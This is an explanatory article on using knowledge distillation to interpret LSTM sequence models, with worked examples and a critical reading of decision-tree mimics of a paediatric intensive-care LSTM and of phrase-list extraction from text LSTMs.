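# Knowledge distillation for interpreting LSTM sequence models

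## What is an LSTM, and what does it mean to distil one?

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences, such as text, speech or the hourly readings of a hospital monitor. It reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps information from earlier elements in vectors of numbers. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and by the mid-2010s researchers were using it for translation, speech recognition, handwriting and image captions. An LSTM often predicts well, but people can't easily interpret the numbers in its vectors.

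Knowledge distillation means training one model to imitate another. Engineers mostly use it to get a smaller model that behaves like the original but takes less compute to run. It can also help researchers understand an LSTM. They fit a simpler model, such as a set of decision trees or a small automaton, to the LSTM's behaviour and study the simpler model instead. This only helps if the simpler model behaves like the LSTM, and even then it may compute its answers differently.

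### One step of an LSTM

An LSTM is a type of recurrent neural network (RNN), which applies the same calculation to each element of a sequence and passes a state vector from step to step. A plain RNN recomputes its whole state at every step. During training, the error signal has to pass back through all of these recomputations, and it tends to vanish or explode along the way. Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, put the practical limit of a plain RNN at connections spanning about 10 to 15 steps.

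The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state, which it updates mostly by addition. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) explain in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* that this helps because addition passes the error signal back unchanged until a forget gate close to zero cuts it off. One full step can be written in six lines.

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1};x_t]+b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
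i_t &= \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1};x_t]+b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
\tilde{C}_t &= \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1};x_t]+b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
C_t &= f_t\odot C_{t-1}+i_t\odot \tilde{C}_t && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1};x_t]+b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t\odot\tanh(C_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ and $C_{t-1}$ are the hidden state and cell state from the previous step, and the square brackets stack two vectors into one. Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, which are the same at every step. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

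Suppose one entry of an LSTM's cell state is 0.8 at the start of a step. The forget gate is 0.9, which scales the entry down to 0.72. The candidate, which is the new content that could be added, is −0.4 and the input gate is 0.5, so the step adds −0.2 and the entry becomes 0.52. The output gate is 0.5, so the matching entry of the hidden state is half of tanh(0.52), or about 0.24. The network makes its prediction from the hidden state, usually through one more layer of weights, and passes both the cell state and the hidden state to the next step.

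Researchers still use LSTMs to study medical time series. In September 2026, Islam and colleagues compared five methods of forecasting the next hour's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation in intensive care. The LSTM did best on one of their two patient databases, and a simpler gated network came close with 64% of the training resources. The study was a benchmark, not a test of a working bedside system, and it left out Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence.

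### Why the state is hard to read

The intensive-care LSTM is hard to interpret partly because it produces so many numbers. Although it is small, with 64 units, it produces 128 state values for each hour of data, or 1,280 over its ten-hour window, to forecast five vital signs.

The larger problem is that single entries rarely mean much alone. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, describe this problem for neural networks in general. The effect of any one hidden unit depends on the values of the others in its layer. The network also relies on a very large number of weak regularities in its training data, and nothing inside it separates the real ones from accidents of the sample. Frosst and Hinton conclude that it seems wise to give up on explaining decisions unit by unit. Recurrence makes such explanations even harder, because the hidden state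 feeds back into all three gates and the candidate at the next step, so tracing one entry means following its effects through all the later steps.

In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) trained an LSTM with only ten hidden dimensions on the Linux kernel's source code, alongside a hidden Markov model. Most of the ten dimensions tracked comment characters, which they took as a sign that the network had spread this one feature over many dimensions.

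Some entries are readable, though. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. A few cells tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, and others tracked brackets, comment blocks or the length of the line. Some kept this information for much more than 100 characters, although training carried the error signal back over only 100.

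Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, describing this work a year later, put the readable share of the memory dimensions at around 10%. The paper by Karpathy and colleagues gives examples but no percentage, and Karpathy's informal estimate in 2015 was about 5%. Both figures are rough and apply to the character models of that time, and even the higher one leaves about nine-tenths of the memory unread.

The networks' behaviour gives the colouring some support. Karpathy and colleagues compared how well an LSTM and a 20-gram model, which uses only the last 20 characters, predicted closing braces in the Linux code. The LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew for distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly faded. So the network does carry information over long stretches of text, but coloured text cannot show how much its prediction of a brace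 depends on the particular cell that seems to track braces.

Several cells had forget gates almost always above 0.9, so they kept nearly all of their contents from step to step. But no cell had an output gate that stayed open throughout, so a cell may hold something that the hidden state does not reflect until much later.

### Teacher, student and soft labels

Distillation can avoid these difficulties. A trained model, the teacher, produces outputs for a set of inputs, and a second model, the student, learns from those outputs. The inputs may be the original training data or new, unlabelled data.

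Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Their students learn from soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to each class, rather than from the correct class alone. In their example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include that information. Soft labels can also identify borderline cases, since, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out, an input with high probabilities for two classes probably lies near the boundary between them.

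The trouble is that trained networks tend to put nearly all of the probability on one class. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the teacher's output with a temperature $T$. The network gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$, and the formula for turning scores into probabilities becomes

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature $T=1$, the softmax gives the model's ordinary output. For two classes with scores 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at $T=1$, and 0.62 and 0.38 at $T=4$. Raising the temperature narrows the gap between the probabilities without changing their order.

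A soft label can show a pattern among the wrong answers only when there are more than two classes, because with two it is really a single number. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At temperature 1, both probabilities are too small to affect the student's training. If we consider only these three digits, raising the temperature to 20 changes the probabilities to 0.54 for the 2, 0.27 for the 3 and 0.19 for the 7, so the student can learn that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

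If the correct answers are available too, the student can learn from both:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,H\!\left(p^{(T)},q^{(T)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,H\!\left(y,q^{(1)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's output, $q$ the student's and $y$ the true label, and the superscripts give the temperature. $H(p,q)=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$ is the cross-entropy, which for a given $p$ is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the training signal from soft labels shrinking in proportion to $1/T^2$. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the soft labels, and *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) passes on the advice to set $\alpha$ close to 1.

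At high temperatures the method reduces to something simpler. Write $v_i$ for the teacher's scores and $z_i$ for the student's, over $N$ classes. The slope of the soft-label loss $C$ (before the factor $T^2$) with respect to one student score is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{T}(q_i-p_i)\approx\frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i-v_i)$$

The approximation uses $e^x\approx 1+x$ for small $x$ and assumes that each model's scores average zero for every case. The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, the slope of a squared error, so a student trained at a very high temperature fits the teacher's raw scores by least squares. This is useful for students such as regression trees, which output plain numbers and can learn from the scores directly.

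A very high temperature is not always best. Lower temperatures give less weight to the teacher's strongly negative scores, which may be mostly noise because training hardly constrains them. When Hinton and colleagues used a student with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. Students meant to be interpreted are usually small, so the 30-unit result is more relevant here, though it comes from neural networks rather than trees or automata.

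On handwritten digits, the large teacher made 67 test errors and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training inputs. Most of the student's errors were then on 3s, but after they raised a single offset, for the class "3", it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. They chose the size of that correction on the test set itself, so that figure is somewhat optimistic. Even so, the student had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the soft labels on other digits.

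### From cheap copies to readable ones

The idea of distillation predates the term. In the 1990s, researchers working on rule extraction turned trained neural networks into if-then rules and decision trees to find out what the networks had learned. Model compression aimed instead to make models smaller. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil showed that a single small model could learn to mimic a large ensemble, a group of models that make predictions together.

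Hinton and colleagues credit Caruana's group and share its aim. In their main practical case, speech recognition, ten networks together classified 61.1% of sound frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for one network and 60.8% for a single distilled network. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) then used the term more broadly, for "transferring knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient model". A convenient model can be one that is small or one that people can understand.

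These two purposes call for different copies. A copy made for efficiency succeeds if it is accurate and needs little computation, even if it is as opaque as its teacher. A copy made for understanding has to be one a person can follow. It also has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, because those are often what people most want explained. This affects training, because adding the true labels to the loss makes the student more accurate but pulls it away from the teacher on the inputs the teacher gets wrong.

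Frosst and Hinton used distillation to get a model whose decisions they could explain. Their student was a decision tree in which each branch applies a learned filter to the whole input. On handwritten digits, the neural network reached 99.21% accuracy, a tree trained on the true labels 94.45%, and a tree trained on a mixture of true labels and the network's predictions 96.76%. These figures don't measure how often the tree and the network give the same answer. That hardly matters for Frosst and Hinton, who use the tree in place of the network and explain the tree's decisions. But someone who keeps using the network and offers the tree as an explanation of it also needs to measure how often the two agree.

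### What there is to copy

The LSTM's final output is the easiest target for distillation. The student takes the whole sequence, or features computed from it, as input and learns to predict the LSTM's probability for each class. Che and colleagues did this with boosted decision trees in health care. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez note that this approach treats the entire LSTM as a black box.

Many LSTMs also give an output at every step. A character model produces a set of probabilities after each character, so a text of a thousand characters yields a thousand soft labels. A student that has to match all of them must handle every prefix of the text as the LSTM does, so it is less likely to get the final answer right by luck.

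A student can also copy the LSTM's hidden states. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained decision trees to predict the value of one hidden dimension from the preceding characters. The trees are a readable account of that dimension, but they leave out what the rest of the network does with the value. Methods that extract a finite automaton often start from hidden states too, treating each group of similar vectors as one state of the automaton.

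Sometimes the student's internal values differ in size or form from the LSTM's and can't sensibly be matched entry by entry. The student can then learn to reproduce the similarities between cases instead. If the LSTM gives two patients nearly the same hidden state, the student should also give them similar internal values, whatever those values are.

### How good is the copy?

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's prediction matches the actual outcome. It can mislead when one outcome is rare. If 10 of 100 patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate but misses every death.

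Medical studies therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model assigns risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who survived. Pairing each patient who died with each who survived gives six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. The model that predicts survival for everyone scores 0.5.

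Accuracy and AUROC both compare a model with the world. Fidelity compares the student with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. The simplest version is label agreement, the share of cases in which both give the same answer. High accuracy on both sides does not guarantee it. Take a yes-or-no task with 100 cases, a teacher that is 90% accurate and a student that is 88% accurate. Their agreement depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

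| Overlap of mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student repeats all of the teacher's mistakes | 88 | 10 | 2 | 98% |
| Mistakes fall independently (on average) | 79.2 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 80.4% |
| No mistake in common | 78 | 0 | 22 | 78% |

So a student that loses only two points of accuracy may disagree with its teacher on 2 cases in 100 or on 22. However, if the two agree on 98% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most two points.

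Label agreement ignores confidence. A teacher at 0.88 and a student at 0.62 both answer yes. To compare the probabilities themselves, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when student and teacher give identical probabilities and grows as these diverge. For 0.88 against 0.62, it is about 0.17, even though both probabilities give the same label. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value, so some studies use a symmetric version that combines both directions.

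Karpathy and colleagues used both kinds of measure to compare networks with each other, without distilling anything. LSTMs resembled other gated networks in which next character they rated most likely, while plain RNNs formed a separate group. Symmetric KL divergence showed that an LSTM at the very start of training predicted much like a network that sees only the last character, and later like networks that see the last two, three and four characters in turn. These networks were similar only in their outputs. Throughout, the LSTM used gates and a memory, which the simpler networks do not have. Even high fidelity is therefore not enough for faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the factors and steps that the teacher actually used.

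## What do decision trees trained to copy a hospital LSTM show?

Hospitals are an obvious place to try using distillation to interpret a model, because doctors are reluctant to act on a risk score that nobody can explain. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, using the records of 398 children with acute lung injury who were on ventilators at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Eighty of the children died. The method, "interpretable mimic learning", trains a set of decision trees (the student) to copy a neural network such as an LSTM (the teacher).

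The networks predicted two outcomes, defined more fully in a later patent on the method, *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Mining and Predictive Modeling* (Liu, Che and Purushotham, 2021). One is death within 60 days of admission, and the other is ventilator-free days, a count that combines survival with time off the ventilator over 28 days. A count of 14 or less is a bad result, and 59% of the children had more than 14.

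### Four days in one row

An LSTM can read a child's measurements day by day, but a decision tree needs a fixed list of inputs. Che and colleagues therefore flattened the records. They laid the measurements from the first four days of ventilation (days 0 to 3) side by side, together with facts that stay the same, such as demographic details and the admission diagnosis. Each child became one row of 109 numbers. (The patent's counts, 27 fixed items and 21 daily ones, would make 111, but nothing below depends on the difference.)

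Mean airway pressure, the average pressure the ventilator maintains in the lungs, takes up four columns of this row. A tree treats these as four separate variables with no order. A single split can test whether the pressure on day 1 was above some threshold, but the tree can detect a rise from day 1 to day 3 only by combining splits on two columns.

The LSTM's input was only the daily measurements, while the trees were given the whole row, including the fixed facts. This difference affects what the trees can explain.

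### How boosted trees copy a network

A single decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions and gives the same answer for every child who ends up in the same leaf. Gradient boosting adds many small trees together, and each new tree corrects what the earlier ones got wrong. After $m$ trees the prediction for a row $x$ is

$$F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\nu\,\gamma_m h_m(x)$$

Here $h_m$ is the new tree, $\gamma_m$ is the weight that reduces the error most, and $\nu$ is a small learning rate that limits how much each tree changes the prediction. Because the students minimise squared error, each new tree fits the gap between the target and the current prediction.

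Suppose the network gives one child a 0.70 risk of death and predicts an average risk of 0.20 across all the children. The boosted model starts from 0.20, so it is 0.50 too low for this child. The first tree puts the child in a leaf where the average shortfall is 0.40. With a weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.24, leaving a gap of 0.46 for the second tree to reduce. Che and colleagues allowed up to 100 trees, each with at most three questions between the root and a leaf.

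The trees get their targets in one of two ways. The direct method uses the network's soft labels. The indirect method uses the network's hidden features, which for a recurrent network are its outputs at every time step, laid end to end. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, learns to predict the true outcome from these features, and the trees learn to copy the regression. Trees trained by the indirect method therefore copy a model built on the network's features, and the network's final layer plays no part in them.

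### The 2015 results

Che and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the children into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth until each group had served as the test set, then repeated the whole procedure five times. The average AUROCs were:

| Model | Mortality | Ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Boosted trees copying the LSTM | 0.767 | 0.736 |
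| Boosted trees trained on the data | 0.723 | 0.763 |
| One tree copying the LSTM | 0.712 | 0.690 |

Copying the LSTM seems to have worked for mortality. The copy scored 0.006 below the LSTM and 0.044 above the same kind of trees trained directly on the outcomes. For ventilator-free days, copying did harm, as the copy scored 0.027 below boosted trees trained directly on the data. One possible reason is that the LSTM was only 0.009 ahead of those trees, which left little to gain from copying it.

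None of these differences is firmly established. A test group holds about 80 children, of whom about 16 died, so a few deaths can change the AUROC a lot. The standard deviations in the 2015 paper are about 0.05 to 0.08, roughly what chance would produce in groups of this size. An average over 25 test groups is steadier, but the repeats reshuffle the same 398 children, so the groups are not independent samples. Because every model was tested on the same children, comparing the models group by group could have detected smaller differences than comparing their averages. The averages alone are weak evidence that copying helps in the mortality result and can hurt in the other.

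### A different teacher in 2016

Che, Purushotham and Liu's *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* followed in 2016 and replaced the LSTM with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent network with two gates and no separate cell state. The patent reports what appears to be the same experiment, on the same number of children from the same hospital. The best teacher combined a GRU for the daily measurements with an ordinary feedforward network for the fixed facts, so the teacher and a student copying it have the same information.

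The patent also gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which depends more on what share of the children flagged as positive are truly positive. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, about 0.20 for mortality and 0.59 for ventilator-free days.

| Model | Mortality AUROC | Mortality AUPRC | Ventilator-free days AUROC | Ventilator-free days AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
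| Boosted trees trained on the data | 0.720 | 0.417 | 0.753 | 0.804 |
| GRU alone | 0.767 | 0.459 | 0.772 | 0.813 |
| GRU with feedforward network | 0.781 | 0.487 | 0.790 | 0.840 |
| Best copy in boosted trees | 0.790 | 0.477 | 0.789 | 0.832 |

This time copying beat direct training on both outcomes, by 0.070 AUROC for mortality and 0.036 for ventilator-free days. The copy's standard deviations were 0.030 and 0.018, so the mortality gain is much harder to attribute to chance than the one in 2015. The direct way of getting targets also did better than the indirect one, with an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.767 for mortality and 0.789 against 0.780 for ventilator-free days.

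Liu and colleagues trained students from three networks in two ways each, so the "best" student for each outcome is the best of six. If they picked it by the same scores that the table reports, those scores are somewhat inflated.

The patent gives several reasons why a copy of a model could do better than a model trained on the original labels. The network may smooth out errors in the records, a probability holds more information than a yes or a no, and a student that fits smooth targets is less likely to overfit. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiment doesn't test them separately.

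### What a doctor can read

The simplest thing to read off the trees is a list of important variables. Each time a tree splits on a variable, the squared error falls by some amount. A variable's importance is the total of these reductions, averaged over all the trees and scaled so that the importances of all the variables add up to 1. For mortality, the patent's top five are:

| Trees copying the network | Trees trained on the data |
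|---|---|
| Base excess, day 0 (0.043) | Oxygen pressure in the blood, day 2 (0.054) |
| SPF, an oxygenation ratio, day 1 (0.043) | Mean airway pressure, day 1 (0.051) |
| Blood pH, day 1 (0.039) | Base excess, day 1 (0.035) |
| PF ratio, day 0 (0.032) | Oxygen share in the air supplied, day 3 (0.034) |
| Mean airway pressure, day 1 (0.031) | PF ratio, day 0 (0.032) |

Base excess measures acid build-up in the blood, and the PF ratio compares the oxygen in the blood with the oxygen in the air supplied. Only two entries appear on both lists. Day 1 counts most in both models, but day 0 comes second in the copy and last in the trees trained on the data. The fixed facts account for about 7% of the total importance in the copy and 14% in the other model.

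Training the trees to copy the LSTM changed which variables they ranked as important as well as their score, as one would hope if they had learned something from the network. But the list of top variables is a limited summary. The top five in the copy account for 19% of the total importance, and it takes 41 to reach 80% (52 for ventilator-free days). An importance score also doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction, and the patent acknowledges that the score doesn't describe how the model uses the variable.

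Partial dependence plots show whether the predicted risk rises or falls as a variable changes. To draw one, researchers set a variable to the same value for every child, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other values. In the copy, the predicted risk of death rises when blood pH on day 0 is below 7.325 (the healthy range is about 7.35 to 7.45). A plot of two variables shows that a large fall in the PF ratio goes with a high predicted risk if base excess is also low, but not by itself. A weakness of these plots is that they average over combinations of values that rarely occur in real patients, because variables such as pH and base excess are closely linked in the body.

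The 2015 paper prints a tree that splits on mean airway pressure on day 1. The patent prints the tree with the largest weight in its mortality model. That tree first splits on whether a lung injury score on day 0 is at most 2.83. Children who meet that condition and also have low values on two measures from day 1 (an oxygenation index and the carbon dioxide pressure in the blood) are in a leaf with 58% of the children, of whom 8% died. Children with a higher injury score, a base excess of at most 0.95 and a peak ventilator pressure above 25.9 on day 3 are in a leaf where 47% died.

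A doctor can follow this and argue with it, but reading it as advice is dangerous. Staff set the pressure on a ventilator, and they turn it up for children whose lungs are failing, so a split on airway pressure may simply record how ill the staff thought the child was. The patent makes this mistake when it suggests that if breathing rate is a major factor in a high predicted risk, the clinician may put the patient on a ventilator to improve the chance of survival. A model that predicts deaths doesn't show that changing one of its inputs would prevent them. The example is also odd because the model was fitted to children who were all on ventilators already.

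### A hundred trees are not one tree

The two leaves described above have values of −0.13 and +0.32. Each value is one term in a sum of up to 100, not a risk of death, and the other trees can outweigh it. To work out one child's prediction by hand, a doctor would have to answer up to 300 questions and add up to 100 numbers. The whole model can have 700 splits.

A single decision tree makes its prediction because the input meets the conditions along one path from root to leaf. The 2023 review *Decision trees* attributes the explanatory power of decision trees to this. Other reviews also describe the boosted copy as interpretable. *Demystifying the Black Box*, on neurocritical care, lists the "intrinsic interpretability of tree structure" among its merits, and *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) says the method produced human-interpretable decision trees. However, the boosted copy predicts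 by summing the outputs of its trees, and that sum is not interpretable in the same way as each tree.

Che and colleagues also tested a more readable copy of the LSTM, a single decision tree. It scored well below the boosted-tree copy, by 0.055 on mortality and 0.046 on ventilator-free days. On both tasks, it also did worse than boosted trees trained without a teacher model.

Still, copying may help the single tree most. In the patent, one tree trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.602 for mortality and 0.579 for ventilator-free days, compared with 0.712 and 0.690 for the 2015 tree that copied the LSTM. The figures come from different experiments, perhaps with different limits on tree size, so the comparison isn't clean, but a gap of 0.11 is large for this dataset.

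A short list of rules may be a better compromise than a single tree. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicted the length of stay for 21,023 adult admissions to intensive care, using 217 variables from the first 24 hours. One decision tree reached an $R^2$ (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.21, and a boosted model of 1,000 trees reached 0.32. Ten rules extracted from the boosted model, few enough to fit on a page, reached 0.31. The study had no LSTM, and using its method on a copy of one would add another round of copying, with its own losses.

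### Do the trees describe the LSTM?

Even if a doctor finds the hundred trees readable, the trees explain the LSTM only if their predictions closely match its predictions. The 2015 paper's tables show how well each model predicts the outcomes, but not how closely the trees match the LSTM.

Two models can have similar AUROCs and still disagree, just as they can with similar accuracies. Among all pairs of one child who died and one who survived, the LSTM and its copy could order anywhere from 0.6% to 46% differently, ignoring ties. The missing measure of fidelity would have been easy to get, because the trees were trained to minimise their squared distance from the soft labels, and the same distance could have been calculated for the test children.

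The training procedure in the patent wasn't aimed purely at fidelity either. Liu and colleagues decided when to stop adding trees by using the AUROC on a validation set, which compares the student's predictions with the actual outcomes, not with the network's predictions. Where the student scored higher than every teacher, as it did for mortality, it can't have been reproducing any of them exactly.

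Another problem with the 2015 trees is that they used fixed facts recorded at admission, which the LSTM never had as input. If a tree splits on one of these facts, it can't be the LSTM's reason for a prediction, though it may stand in for something the LSTM did use. For example, blood gases and an admission severity score both reflect how ill a child is, so a tree can match an LSTM that relies on blood gases by splitting on the score. A student can also have fewer inputs than the LSTM. In *A Knowledge Distillation Approach for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2023), an LSTM that predicted death among 7,663 sepsis patients used 47 features, more than its student, which was not a set of trees. The researchers hoped that the student could manage without the extra features. It might, but its explanations could not then include any of them, even if the LSTM relied on them.

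The 2015 paper also claims that clinicians validated its findings, and the patent says that doctors "corroborated" the patterns in its plots. Neither describes a study, so readers can't tell how many doctors took part, what they looked at, or whether they ever rejected a pattern. Even a careful study of this kind would mostly test whether the patterns are plausible. Doctors already know that acidic blood is a bad sign, and trees trained without any network can find that too.

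### Larger data

The evidence comes from only 398 children, and there has been little direct replication. Boosted trees have also worked well as students on other health data. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), the teachers were large networks pretrained to handle tables, and the students included LightGBM, a common program for boosted trees. Across 16 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the distilled LightGBM models kept 98.8 to 99.6% of the teachers' AUROC and did better than LightGBM with its default training on the data.

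By the same measure, the 2015 trees kept 99% of the LSTM's AUROC for mortality and 95% for ventilator-free days. Such percentages overstate how well a student matches its teacher, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Above that baseline, the trees kept 87% of the LSTM's advantage for ventilator-free days. Also, the teachers in the 2026 study took tables as input, so they had no memory of a sequence for a student to learn.

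The closest thing to a replication with an LSTM is *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Predicting all-cause 30-day ICU Readmissions* (Rafi, Pakbin and Pentyala, 2018), a student project at Texas A&M University. It predicted which patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of tens of thousands of intensive-care patients, would return to intensive care within 30 days. An LSTM processed 17 variables over time, and a feedforward network processed 83 fixed ones, including lab results averaged over time. The boosted trees learned from a weighted sum of the two networks' soft labels.

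The trees trained to copy the LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.709, barely higher than the 0.704 for boosted trees trained on the data. The LSTM itself was little better than guessing after a single pass through the training data, scoring 0.549 in the results table and 0.526 in the text. The feedforward network scored 0.705. Rafi and colleagues list the ten most important variables in the copy, with the variation in red blood cell size, bicarbonate and a clotting time at the top. The list may well be useful for predicting readmissions, but because the LSTM performed so poorly on the sequences, the list is almost no evidence of what an LSTM learned from them.

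## Can an LSTM that reads text be reduced to a list of phrases?

The hospital trees needed every record flattened into the same fixed columns, which doesn't work well for text because reviews differ in length and a telling phrase can appear anywhere. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) describes a method that calculates how much each word contributes to an LSTM's output, collects the phrases that contribute most, and turns the ranked list into a classifier. The list is derived from the LSTM's gates and cell states rather than learned from soft labels, as the trees were.

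### One factor per word

After the last word, at step $T$, the LSTM multiplies its hidden state by a vector of weights $w_k$ to get a score for class $k$, and the softmax takes the exponential of that score. The hidden state is $o_T\odot\tanh(C_T)$. Since the cell state starts at zero, $\tanh(C_T)$ is the sum of all its changes from one word to the next. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the output splits into one factor per word:

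$$e^{w_k\cdot h_T}=\prod_{j=1}^{T}\beta_{k,j},\qquad \beta_{k,j}=\exp\!\big(w_k\cdot(o_T\odot(\tanh C_j-\tanh C_{j-1}))\big)$$

These factors are the cell-change scores. A score above 1 counts for the class, a score below 1 counts against it, and a score of 1 makes no difference.

Scoring each word by how much it changes the cell can mislead, because an LSTM can forget what earlier words added. Suppose the memory has a single cell and the text has two words. Word 1 adds 0.8 to the cell. At word 2, the forget gate is 0.25, which cuts the 0.8 to 0.2, and word 2 then adds −0.5, so the cell ends at −0.3. Based on changes in the cell, word 1 contributed 0.8 and word 2 contributed −1.1, but only 0.2 of word 1's contribution is left at the end.

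Murdoch and Szlam therefore also wrote the final cell state as a sum in which every later forget gate shrinks what a word added:

$$C_T=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{T}f_m\Big)\odot i_j\odot\tilde{C}_j$$

In the example, the terms are 0.2 for word 1 and −0.5 for word 2. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe this as measuring how much of the cell state "survives" until the last step. To get a factor for each word, Murdoch and Szlam add up the terms in reading order and use the change in the tanh of the running total. With an output gate of 1 and a class weight of 1, the two methods give:

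| Scores | Word 1 | Word 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-change | 1.94 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Forget-gate | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Both splits reproduce the LSTM's output exactly, so we can't use exactness to decide which one is right. Murdoch and Szlam prefer the forget-gate scores because the cell-change scores flagged too many irrelevant words. When the question was who starred in the film *West Is West*, the forget-gate scores highlighted "it stars" and the actor's name and stayed at 1 for most other words, while the cell-change scores fluctuated from word to word.

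Neither method completely isolates a word's effect. The input gate and the candidate at word 2 depend on the hidden state from word 1, so the −0.5 may be partly due to word 1.

### From factors to a ranked list

There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so Murdoch and Szlam kept only runs of consecutive words in which every word had a factor above 1.1 for one of the classes. The resulting phrases are one to five words long.

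To score a phrase, the method multiplies the factors of its words at each place the phrase occurs, averages these products separately for the two classes, and divides the larger average by the smaller. Suppose a phrase occurs twice, with products of 1.5 and 1.3 for the positive class and 0.8 and 0.6 for the negative class. The averages are 1.4 and 0.7, so the phrase is positive, with a score of 2. If the averages were reversed, the phrase would be negative, with the same score.

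They then sorted the phrases by score. To classify a new document, the program searches it for each phrase, starting with the highest-scoring, and stops at the first one it finds. The document gets that phrase's class, whatever else it contains.

The lists are easy to read. For Yelp reviews, the positive phrases include "hidden gem" and "love love love this place", and the negative ones include "worst customer service ever" and "not worth the money". A list can handle negation, as in the last example, if it includes the whole negated phrase.

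### How well the lists predict

Murdoch and Szlam tested the lists on two sentiment tasks, Yelp reviews (about 160 words on average) and single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They also built lists from gradients, which measure how much a small change to a word's vector would change the training loss.

The third test, WikiMovies, has more than 100,000 questions about films, with answers contained in Wikipedia articles. The LSTM reads the question, then reads an article with the question's vector attached to every word, and estimates whether each possible answer, such as a name, is correct. In this test, the phrases have to end with a possible answer, as in "written by" followed by any name. The program returns the answer at the end of the highest-ranked matching phrase.

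| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from forget-gate scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from cell-change scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Accounting for later forgetting improved results by about 5 points on Yelp and WikiMovies. On the Treebank, the forget-gate lists did 1.2 points worse than the cell-change lists, although Murdoch and Szlam write that they do at least as well. The difference is about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences, so it may well be chance. The Treebank's sentences are also short, which leaves the LSTM less time to forget anything.

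WikiMovies has the smallest gap between the LSTM and its best phrase list, probably because Wikipedia introduces films in stock phrases. The gap varied with the type of question. Both got 88% when finding a film from its writer, but the list got 38% and the LSTM 49% when finding a film from a descriptive tag.

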